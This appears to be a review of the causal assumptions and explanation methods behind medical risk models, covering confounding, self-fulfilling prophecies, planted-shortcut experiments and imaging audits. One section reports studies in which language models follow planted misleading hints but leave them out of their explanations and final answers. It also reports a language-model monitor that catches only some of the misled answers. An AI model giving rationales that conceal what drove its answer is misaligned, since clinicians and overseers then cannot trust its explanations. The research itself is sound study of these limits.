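Researchers can estimate untreated risk from records if three main assumptions hold, which Tjandra and colleagues discuss in detail. There must be no unmeasured confounding, so the records have to contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. There must be overlap, which here means that some patients of every kind went without the treatment. And there must be consistency, meaning that "treated" and "untreated" each refer to the same care for everyone. (One patient's treatment must also not affect another patient's outcome, which can fail with infections.)

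Under these assumptions, the untreated risk is:

P(Y|X, do(no treatment)) = Σ P(Y|X, Z = z, no treatment) × P(Z = z|X)

Here Z stands for any confounders not included in X, and the sum is over all their values z. Researchers calculate the death rate among untreated patients separately for each value of Z, then average these rates, weighting each by how common that value is among all patients with characteristics X, treated or not. If only chance decided which asthmatic patients missed intensive care in the invented hospital, no Z is needed, and the answer is the 25% death rate among those who missed it.

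In a second hypothetical hospital, intensive care has no effect. One in ten of its asthmatic patients is very frail. Doctors keep these patients out of intensive care, but nobody records that they are frail. The death rate is 25% for frail patients and 8% for the rest, with or without intensive care.

The two hospitals have identical records. In both, 90% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care and 8% of those die, while 25% of the asthmatic patients who don't go die. Training on either hospital's records would therefore produce the same model, with the same explanations. Yet without intensive care, 25% of asthmatic patients would die in the first hospital and 9.7% in the second. An explanation method uses only the model and the data, so it cannot show which hospital the records came from, however faithful it is.

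This is why Tjandra and colleagues say that the absence of unmeasured confounding can't be verified in observational data. Researchers can get evidence that explaining the model doesn't provide, either by asking people who know how doctors chose the treatment or by running a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

One explanation method, *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026), does address confounding directly. It compares treated and untreated patients after adjusting for only some of the recorded variables, measures how far the result is from the one it gets by adjusting for all of them, and divides this gap among the variables. The scores were close to zero on data from a randomized trial, as they should be. In data on heart catheterization, the method identified a measure of how ill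 patients were on arrival as a confounder, which is medically plausible. But it defines the bias as zero once it has adjusted for every recorded variable. In the second hospital it would give frailty no score, because frailty isn't in the records.

Overlap is easier to check. Tjandra and colleagues suggest training a model to predict who received the treatment. If it predicts this very well, the treated and untreated groups contain few comparable patients. Explaining a mortality model can't replace this check, because that model predicts who died, not who was treated. If the invented hospital had sent every asthmatic patient to intensive care, the 25% would not appear anywhere in its records. The problem was extreme in the real pneumonia data, where every patient was in hospital and none was at home.

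Consistency can fail even when overlap holds. In hospital records, "no intensive care" means a bed on an ordinary ward, with nurses and oxygen nearby. Once doctors use the model to decide on admission, the same label means being sent home. The invented example assumed that the two were equally safe, but a real hospital would have to check, and the model's explanation couldn't show whether they were.

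### Self-fulfilling prophecies

In the invented hospital, the deaths at home would eventually show that the predictions for asthmatic patients were wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a more troubling case, in which a model harms patients while its measured performance stays the same or improves. They illustrate this general result with a cancer centre that withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, who would benefit most from it.

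Van Amsterdam and colleagues use a deliberately simple setup in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as whether the tumour grows fast. Before doctors have the model, they ignore this feature and treat either everyone or no one. Once they have it, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. These are the patients with the best outlook if the outcome is good, such as survival, and those at highest risk if it is bad, such as a heart attack. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if a group of patients does worse under the new policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it.

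Doctors used to treat both groups alike and now treat only one, so the new policy changes treatment for just one group. If that group's outcomes become less similar to the other group's, the model can separate the two more easily and its AUROC rises. If they become more similar, the AUROC falls. Neither change is good or bad in itself. The table shows what a change in AUROC means in each situation, provided the mix of patients stays the same.

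| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook, and the treatment makes no group worse off, the model is always self-fulfilling. This holds whether the model predicted well or badly on the old records.

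Suppose, as an invented example, that half the patients at the cancer centre have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, survival stays at 60% in the slow group but drops to 20% in the fast group. The model's AUROC is 0.60 on the old records, from when everyone received radiotherapy. After the centre stops treating the fast group, half as many of those patients survive, but the AUROC rises to 0.71.

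Van Amsterdam and colleagues tested whether harmful self-fulfilling models arise only under extreme conditions by calculating the results for a large grid of hypothetical situations. They varied how common the feature was, how strongly it predicted the outcome and how well the treatment worked in each group. The treatment changed the odds of the outcome by a factor of at most 2.5 in the group without the feature, which is a moderate effect. These models still appeared when the researchers kept only treatments that help patients on average, and when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

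The calculations show that ordinary treatment effects are enough to cause the problem, but they don't show how many real models have it. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such mixed policies to future work.

### What monitoring can detect

The asthma example fits the third row of the table if "treatment" means admission, since everyone in the old records was in hospital. The model rates asthmatic patients as safer than others, the hospital sends them home, and they die more often than the others. If the hospital sent home 40 asthmatic patients, it would expect about four deaths and see about ten. Monitoring could detect this if someone followed up the patients at home and counted the asthmatic ones separately. But the old policy would have prevented about six of those deaths.

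In the radiotherapy example, staff who monitored only the AUROC would see no reason to intervene. They could detect the harm by checking calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The model predicted 40% survival for the fast group, but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setup, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. So a model that helps patients must also become less well calibrated, because they do better than it predicted. Staff therefore need to check whether outcomes are better or worse than predicted, and rule out other changes at the hospital that could explain the difference.

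Retraining the model on recent data, a common response to lost calibration, would make matters worse in this example. The new model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is their survival rate without radiotherapy. It would pass both calibration and AUROC checks, and the recent data would include no treated patients from this group to show that radiotherapy would have improved their survival.

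*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests, as a partial remedy, giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This requires enough patients whose treatment the model did not affect, and there may be none where doctors follow the model strictly. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some stem-cell transplant recipients. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer offers them the treatment.

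A prediction can prevent learning in this way even when it harms nobody. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because a model predicts death, and the patient dies. If treatment would have failed anyway, the prophecy was operative and did the patient no harm. But the doctors see the patient die whether or not treatment would have worked, so they can't tell whether the prediction was right.

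### Can clinicians supply the missing knowledge?

A defender of explanations can accept all of this and reply that an explanation doesn't have to be causal to be useful. Clinicians have knowledge that the model lacks, and an explanation lets them apply it. Caruana and colleagues similarly write that their readmission model is not causal and that human experts have to infer the reasons behind its terms.

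The reply works for asthma, because a doctor doesn't need to know that asthmatic patients' untreated risk is 25% to refuse to send them home. It also works for the blood pressure medication in PREDICT, since any doctor would guess why people who take it have more heart attacks. In both cases the reader can name the feature, and the direction of its effect is surprising.

If either condition is missing, the explanation is of little use to the clinician. When a model spreads the effect of asthma over several proxies, no single input represents it. A simpler model can also lack the pattern altogether. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the rule learner in the 1990s pneumonia project found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural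 network had probably learned both patterns. Nobody could have discovered those patterns by reading the rules.

A doctor is unlikely to be surprised by the model's explanation when treatment weakens an effect without reversing it, as it may have done for cancer in the pneumonia model. Suppose a condition carries a 40% risk without treatment and a 15% risk with good care, while other patients have an 11% risk. The model's term for the condition is +0.36 in log-odds, although the untreated risk would require +1.69. Both terms are positive, as a doctor would expect.

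The radiotherapy example is worse in this respect. An oncologist expects patients with fast-growing tumours to die sooner, and a faithful explanation of the model would match that expectation. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, which is what matters for the decision. The oncologist may well know this, but an explanation of a survival prediction gives her no particular reason to think of it.

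Readers may not question a surprising term even when its name is clear. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of death from Covid-19, based on the records of more than 17 million British adults, in which current smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers. The likely reason is that the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so the terms for those diseases accounted for some of the harm that smoking does. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) explains that comparisons like this can't answer "what if" questions, because changing one input while holding its consequences fixed does not describe what would happen if someone actually changed it.

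The Covid-19 paper warned readers not to interpret its model causally. Policy-makers still concluded at first that smoking was protective, and France came close to excluding smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people. They had noticed the surprising term for smoking, but took it as a discovery when it should have made them doubt their causal reading of the model.

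## Experiments that plant a false signal and test whether explanations reveal it

Policy-makers could misread the smoking term only because it was visible in the Covid-19 model. A post hoc explanation of a deep neural network may leave out a dangerous correlation. Researchers can test for this by planting a shortcut and checking whether the explanation reveals it.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a false signal in medical images and tested whether explanations revealed it. They imagined an engineer who has to check a trained network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images.

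Earlier studies had mixed results. In one demonstration, researchers used LIME to show that a network was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. But in another study, participants struggled to find mistakes in a model of house prices, even though the model was linear and they could see its coefficients. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the successes often involved signals somebody had already suspected.

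### Planting the signal and checking that it worked

The main experiment used X-rays of children's hands, from which radiologists estimate how mature the bones are. The training set had 12,282 images in five age groups. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the images from one group, the children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network on the full set. The tag has no medical connection with age, but in these data it identified the group perfectly. In other versions, they added vertical stripes or blurred the background instead.

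They repeated the experiment with 5,778 knee X-rays, graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and with photographs of ten breeds of dog.

A network does not always use a planted signal, so the researchers had to confirm that each network relied on it. They took signal-free images that the network had not assigned to the target group, added the signal, and measured the proportion that the network then assigned to that group. This proportion is the spurious score. If adding the tag to 100 such hand X-rays makes the network classify 90 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The experiment therefore left out networks that rely only partly on a signal, which are probably harder to detect.

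The score is also a simple test for a suspected shortcut. Anyone who wonders about the tag can add it to some images and see whether the predictions change, without using an explanation. Explanations could, however, help people discover signals that nobody has thought to test.

### How the three kinds of explanation work

**Gradient saliency** takes one image and one class, such as pre-puberty, and calculates for each pixel how fast the network's score for that class would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. It then drops the plus or minus signs and draws the sizes as a heat map, which shows that a region matters but not whether it raises or lowers the score. That would be a serious loss for a treatment-induced signal like the asthma term, which looked suspicious only because of its direction.

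Plain gradients can also miss a signal whose effect on the score has levelled off. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a tag's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. At brightness 1, a small change in brightness does not affect the score, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the tag would cut the score from 1 to 0. A variant called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over a series of images between a baseline, often all black, and the real image, then multiplying the average by the total change in brightness. In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the series and 0 for the second, so the average is 1 and the method attributes the whole score of 1 to the tag.

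Adebayo and colleagues tested two more variants. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image repeatedly, 50 times in this study, and averages the resulting gradients. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation, discarding negative values as it works backwards through the network. Its maps look clean, but Adebayo and colleagues cite several earlier studies which found that maps from methods of this type do not depend on what the network's later layers have learned. Such maps can't fully explain how the network reached its answer.

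**Concept activation** asks whether a class depends on something that the user names, such as the wrist or a hospital tag. The version that Adebayo and colleagues used, called TCAV, has four steps:

1. The user collects images that contain the concept and images that don't.
2. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that one of its inner layers produces for each image.
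3. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, which gives a direction in the layer that corresponds to the concept.
4. The method measures how the score for a class changes when the activations move in that direction.

A radiologist marked six anatomical concepts for the hand X-rays, including the wrist and several sets of finger joints, with 325 images for each concept. The researchers trained the linear classifier 100 times to guard against directions that arose by chance.

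**Training-point ranking** looks for the training images that most affected a prediction. The standard calculation, called an influence function, estimates what would happen to the error on a test image if one training image counted for slightly more:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

L is the network's error on an image, and ∇L describes how that error changes with each of the network's parameters. H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average training error curves around the fitted parameters. A negative result means giving the training image more weight would reduce the error on the test image.

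These influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network and calculated influence for the linear model instead. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. The ranking therefore explains a close copy of the network, and differences between the two are another possible source of error.

With all these methods, someone has to choose what to examine. Saliency and training-point ranking can reveal the tag if the user applies them to a tagged image, and concept activation can reveal it if the user thinks to test "hospital tag" as a concept. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may do neither.

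### What the heat maps showed

Adebayo and colleagues scored the saliency maps with the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

They made three main comparisons. The first, for a user who knows the signal, compares the flawed network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The second simulates a user who doesn't know the signal and has only clean images, and compares the flawed network's maps with a normal network's. High similarity is bad here because it means the flawed network's maps look normal. The third measures false alarms by comparing the two networks' maps of tagged images. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal tag-only map, which it should not resemble.

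The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues did not give the last comparison for blur.

| Comparison | Tag, plain gradients | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, plain gradients | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Flawed and normal networks, clean images | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Flawed and normal networks, images with the signal | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
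| Normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

The score of 0.65 suggests that plain gradients can reveal the tag to someone who knows to look for it. But a normal network, which did not use the tag, produced maps that scored 0.56 against the same ideal, so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have little basis for deciding whether the network used it. With the dog photographs, the normal networks scored higher (0.76) than the flawed ones (0.71).

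Guided backpropagation scored best at finding a known tag, but it also had the most false alarms. Its maps of clean images were very similar for flawed and normal networks, which fits the earlier finding that such maps depend only partly on what the network has learned.

All four saliency methods failed to reveal blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. The highest score for a known blur on the hand X-rays was 0.21. A heat map can highlight a tag because the tag is an object in one place, but a blurred background covers a large area and contains no distinct object to highlight. Even a map that correctly highlighted the background would not show the reader that the problem was blur.

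The 0.37 for clean images is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps did not reveal an unknown tag, but 0.37 is weak similarity on their own scale. The flawed network's maps therefore looked different from the normal network's, and that difference could count as a warning.

The engineer could not use this warning because she has only one network. If she had a second one that she knew to be normal, she could deploy that instead. The published tables also don't show how similar the maps of two normal networks would be. Networks trained from different random starting points may produce somewhat different maps, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the tag.

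### Concepts and training images

Concept activation did better with visible signals, but it failed to detect blur. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the flawed networks' results differed from the normal networks', with no sign of false alarms. When they tested only the six anatomical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between flawed and normal networks, even for the tag, so a radiologist who checked that the network responded to the wrist and finger joints would have found nothing unusual.

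They also tried ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Training-point ranking could mislead in a different way. When the test image contained the signal, the flawed network's most influential training images more often contained it too, which is a useful clue for someone who knows what to look for. But one standard check of such rankings counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image, and flawed networks scored higher on it than normal ones. Every training image with the signal belonged to a single class, so relying on the signal made the rankings look more coherent.

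### 200 people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study, because similarity scores don't show what a person would conclude from the explanations. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept activation scores, influential training images or, as a control, no explanation. The table shows the median ratings.

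| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Flawed model, uninformed | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the flawed models with any method. Informed participants conclusively rejected them only with concept activation, where the signal appeared by name among the other concepts.

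The explanations did have some effect on uninformed participants, who gave the flawed models a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without one. Adebayo and colleagues mark all three results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and concept activation, the flawed models also scored a point below the normal ones, but with training images the two scored the same. Some participants apparently noticed something odd, but their ratings were typically lukewarm rather than refusals.

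Clinicians may still be able to use explanations. The participants were judging dogs, and a radiologist knows far more about X-rays than most people know about telling breeds apart. She might recognize that a hospital tag has nothing to do with bone age. However, many of the participants knew more about machine learning than a typical doctor does, and their task was to decide whether the model was fit to use. A doctor who sees one explanation during a consultation has a different task and less time. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether they would do better or worse than these participants.

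The study gives reason to doubt the common plan of showing explanations to hospital staff and waiting for someone to notice a problem. Even informed participants did not reject the flawed model when they saw heat maps. If staff need to know the signal beforehand, the hospital could test for it directly by adding it to some images.

### A reply: the information is there, but people can't see it

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the similarity scores Adebayo and colleagues used to measure success. The scores use different units for different kinds of explanation, so nobody can compare a heat map with a training-point ranking. They also lack a clear zero. Cardozo and colleagues made a set of ideal heat maps and a set of pure noise, and measured how well each matched the correct answer. The ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise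 0.965.

That result casts some doubt on the original measures, though it may not apply to them directly. Adebayo and colleagues reported similarity scores close to zero for two random images in their own tests. The two teams may have calculated similarity differently or used noise of different strength.

The alternative is to replace the human reader with a second neural network and test whether it can distinguish flawed models from normal ones by their explanations. For each planted signal, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models. They trained the second network, which they call the classifier, on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. For every kind of explanation, the score is the proportion the classifier gets right, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

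The images were simple computer-generated shapes, not medical scans, and the signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. On the first dataset, the classifier scored 0.72 to 0.83 with heat maps, 0.80 to 0.89 with influential training images, and 0.71 to 0.74 with concepts. On the second, it scored at least 0.99 with heat maps for all three signals, but as low as 0.57 with concepts.

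The classifier often succeeded on images where a person would see nothing. On the second dataset, it identified flawed models almost perfectly from heat maps of clean images outside the class with the planted signal. Cardozo and colleagues concluded that explanations contain substantial information about spurious correlations, often in a form that people cannot perceive.

This result is compatible with the user study, because an explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut that its reader doesn't see. Both papers have "unknown" in their titles, but the signal was less unknown to the classifier than to the engineer. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models with the same planted signal, all correctly labelled as flawed. A hospital that could build such a collection would already know which signal it was looking for. The experiment did not test whether a classifier trained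 on models that relied on squares could detect one that relied on stripes, which would be closer to finding an unknown signal.

### Newer tools and more realistic signals

A pasted tag is a crude imitation of the signals in real hospital data. *SpurBreast* (2025) offers a more realistic test set of breast MRI scans. It examined over 100 features of the patients, scanners and imaging protocols, and identified the scanner's magnetic field strength and the image's orientation as especially strong spurious signals. Field strength affects the whole image, so it would be as hard to show on a heat map as blur.

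Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a signal that comes from treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray. A network that relies on the drain will find patients who have already been treated and may miss those who still need treatment. To plant this signal, they selected 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did.

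They then looked for the shortcut with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, in the hope that each will correspond to something a person can recognise. From 12,288 features, they kept the 120 that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from the others. They then asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe each one and score how likely it was to be a spurious cue.

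When the researchers asked specifically about tubes and lines, the language model scored 24 features at least 8 out of 10. When they asked more generally about cues that were not evidence of disease, it scored 38 features that high. These included chest drains, heart monitor leads, text printed on the image, and image borders. The tool therefore produced a written list of possible misleading cues, which is closer to what the engineer needs than a heat map.

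Fel and colleagues tested the list by retraining the final classification step with a penalty for relying on the suspicious features. They divided the test patients into four groups, by whether they had a collapsed lung and whether they had a drain, and measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. That accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on data in which drains were equally common in patients with and without a collapsed lung. Several versions of the automatic method equalled or exceeded 56.0%.

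The result is promising, but 56% is still poor, and each group in the test set had only 25 patients. The language model wasn't given drain labels, but the general prompt instructed it to look for medical equipment, so the search wasn't fully blind. The researchers then used 600 X-rays, balanced with the help of drain labels, to turn the model's list into a correction. A hospital wouldn't have such a set for an unknown shortcut. Because the researchers judged the list mainly by how much the retrained classifier improved, the experiment doesn't establish how many of the 38 features were real shortcuts or how many shortcuts were missing from the list.

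Sparse autoencoders have a broader problem with stability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from language models that the features an autoencoder finds depend on the data used to train it. In one study, a feature associated with refusing requests appeared in chat conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text. Changing a feature can also have different effects on similar inputs, or affect several behaviours at once.

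Lee and colleagues also give a hypothetical example that applies to the chest drains. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell from those data whether a neuron represents "doctor" or "male". In the X-rays that Fel and colleagues selected, a feature that activates for a drain also activates for a collapsed lung. To decide what the feature represents, someone has to examine X-rays that show one without the other. Lee and colleagues therefore want explanations that a further test could prove wrong.

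*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) applied a tool called BEE to a classifier that reads chest X-ray reports and decides whether they describe any abnormality. BEE identified "chest examination" as a phrase that the classifier wrongly associated with normal reports, although nobody had planted this signal. To test the finding, the developers added the phrase to every report. This should have changed nothing, but the classifier's recall (the share of abnormal reports it detected) fell slightly, by 2.2%.

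Other researchers hope to trace a shortcut through the individual components of a network. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, no one had previously identified the internal circuit behind a spurious correlation in a medical model built on the vision transformer, a common type of image network.

### Do written rationales mention the cue that changed the answer?

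Large language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which seem easier to interpret than a heat map. Researchers can test these explanations by adding a misleading cue to a question, checking whether the answer changes, and looking for the cue in the explanation. The tests below use medical exam questions, so they can show whether explanations are faithful but not whether risk predictions are safe.

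*Walk the Talk?* (2025), an early medical test, used no planted cue. It compared how much each fact in a question affected a model's answer with how much the model's explanation implied that it did. On 30 exam questions, GPT-3.5 had a faithfulness score of 0.50, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.18 to 0.77. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. Clinical test results tended to affect the answers strongly, but the explanations did not consistently reflect this.

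*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. Without a hint, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did so in 51% of cases. The researchers counted mentions with a keyword search, which may have missed subtle ones.

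Afolabi and colleagues also removed the information behind each step of the model's reasoning from the question, one step at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. They take this as evidence that the stated steps often did not drive the prediction. But if a question contained several clues to the same diagnosis, the model might have used the removed clue and still reached the same answer from the others.

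Most current systems also write a reasoning trace, a longer text that comes before the final response and may be hidden from users. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the trace with the final response. They added one of two false cues to 8,627 medical questions, either a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong option or an unsupported statement that the option was correct.

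The bare assertion misled all three models in the study more often than the made-up evidence did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% after the made-up evidence. The figures were 62% and 43% for gpt-oss-120b, a large model whose trace is public, and 73% and 63% for a smaller model, R1-14B. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while attributing it to the patient raised the rate by 4.

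Linzmayer and Elhadad then checked the traces and final responses for 1,153 of the questions for any mention of the cue. It was missing in 2–19% of the traces and 10–93% of the final responses, depending on the model and the type of cue. The bare assertion, which had misled the models most, was missing in at least 73% of each model's final responses. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar gap outside medicine. An approximate keyword count found acknowledgments of hints in 93.0% of gpt-oss-120b's traces and in none of its final answers.

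These rates depend on what counts as disclosure. Linzmayer and Elhadad counted any reference to the cue. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) requires the text to acknowledge that the cue was the reason for the answer. A trace that mentions a colleague's suggestion and then presents the answer as an independent conclusion would count as disclosure only under the first rule.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues for a more lenient standard, under which written reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, because the hint may work by changing the reasoning. In one of its examples, the model skips options it considered when there was no hint.

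Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 40 of R1-14B's traces that led to the wrong option without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and let the model finish. When the original cue was made-up evidence, the model chose the wrong option half the time once it had about a third of the trace. When the cue was a bare assertion, it needed about 70%. Since the cue was no longer present, the reasoning itself must have been leading the model to the wrong answer.

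Such a trace may faithfully record the steps that led to the answer, but a doctor reading it won't learn why those steps went wrong. To notice the skipped options, she would need to see what the model wrote without the hint. The engineer had the same difficulty when she had no normal network to compare with hers.

An automatic monitor may help. Linzmayer and Elhadad used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether something other than the clinical evidence had influenced an answer. They set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the answers given without a cue. The monitor caught 46% of the misled answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's traces, and 78% when the researchers also described what to look for. They had written that description using the same data, so the 78% may be optimistic. The monitor never caught more than 32% from final responses alone. A hospital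 could check only the final responses of GPT-5.4, because its provider withholds the trace.

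## Audits of medical imaging models and how the shortcuts were found

Unlike researchers who plant a false signal, auditors of an existing model have to find the shortcut themselves. The best-known audits of medical imaging models appeared between 2018 and 2023. The models are old by today's standards, but the audits are still useful because they record how people noticed each problem, which was usually not by reading an explanation.

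### Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

Several of these audits use ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on this collection to recognise 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

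A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. When the team split the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible, the AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The gap was not visible in the overall AUROC of 0.87 because 80% of the cases had a drain.

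The drain is a sign that the patient has already been treated. A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so the network did best on the patients who least needed a diagnosis. A hospital that used the network to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first could leave the urgent ones waiting.

A year before the radiologist's discovery, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had warned that a network might learn to detect drains in the NIH images. The warning appeared in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, an early version of their pneumonia study, which cited a December 2017 blog post by Oakden-Rayner about problems with the collection. Oakden-Rayner had found the drains by looking at the images, and the audit confirmed that they mattered.

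The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the network relied on the drain, because a pneumothorax that needs a drain may also be larger and easier to see. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain, because the three AUROCs are not quite consistent. If the network had ranked both groups against the same X-rays of patients without a pneumothorax, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91.

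*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. The researchers used software to find groups of images on which networks for detecting pneumothorax did unusually badly. They suspected that chest drains were involved, partly because of the earlier work. The networks performed differently for men and women, and drains were not equally common in both. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains could not explain the gap, it was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the drain shortcut had caused much of the gap.

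Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had tried a simple version of this automatic search. They took the numbers that the network calculates for each image just before its final answer, and used a standard algorithm to group images with similar numbers. Among the pneumothorax cases, 84% of the images in the group with few errors showed a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. The same method failed to separate the problem cases in a collection of bone X-rays. Even when the method works, someone has to look at the groups and recognise what the images have in common.

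### Hospitals, departments and scanners

Zech and colleagues tested whether a neural network that detects pneumonia at one hospital would work at another, using 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

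The combined score of 0.931 overstated how well the network could detect pneumonia within either of the original hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on images from NIH alone. The combined score was higher because the network could also rank Mount Sinai's patients, who had far more pneumonia, above those from NIH. In Indiana, it distinguished patients with pneumonia from the rest about as well as it had within either original hospital, so the lower score there doesn't show a failure to cope with a new hospital.

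To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When they strengthened the shortcut by setting the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

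The researchers later used heat maps to explain a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital. The maps highlighted the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of token differed between hospitals. This finding was useful, but it showed only that the images contained information about the hospital, not that the pneumonia network used it.

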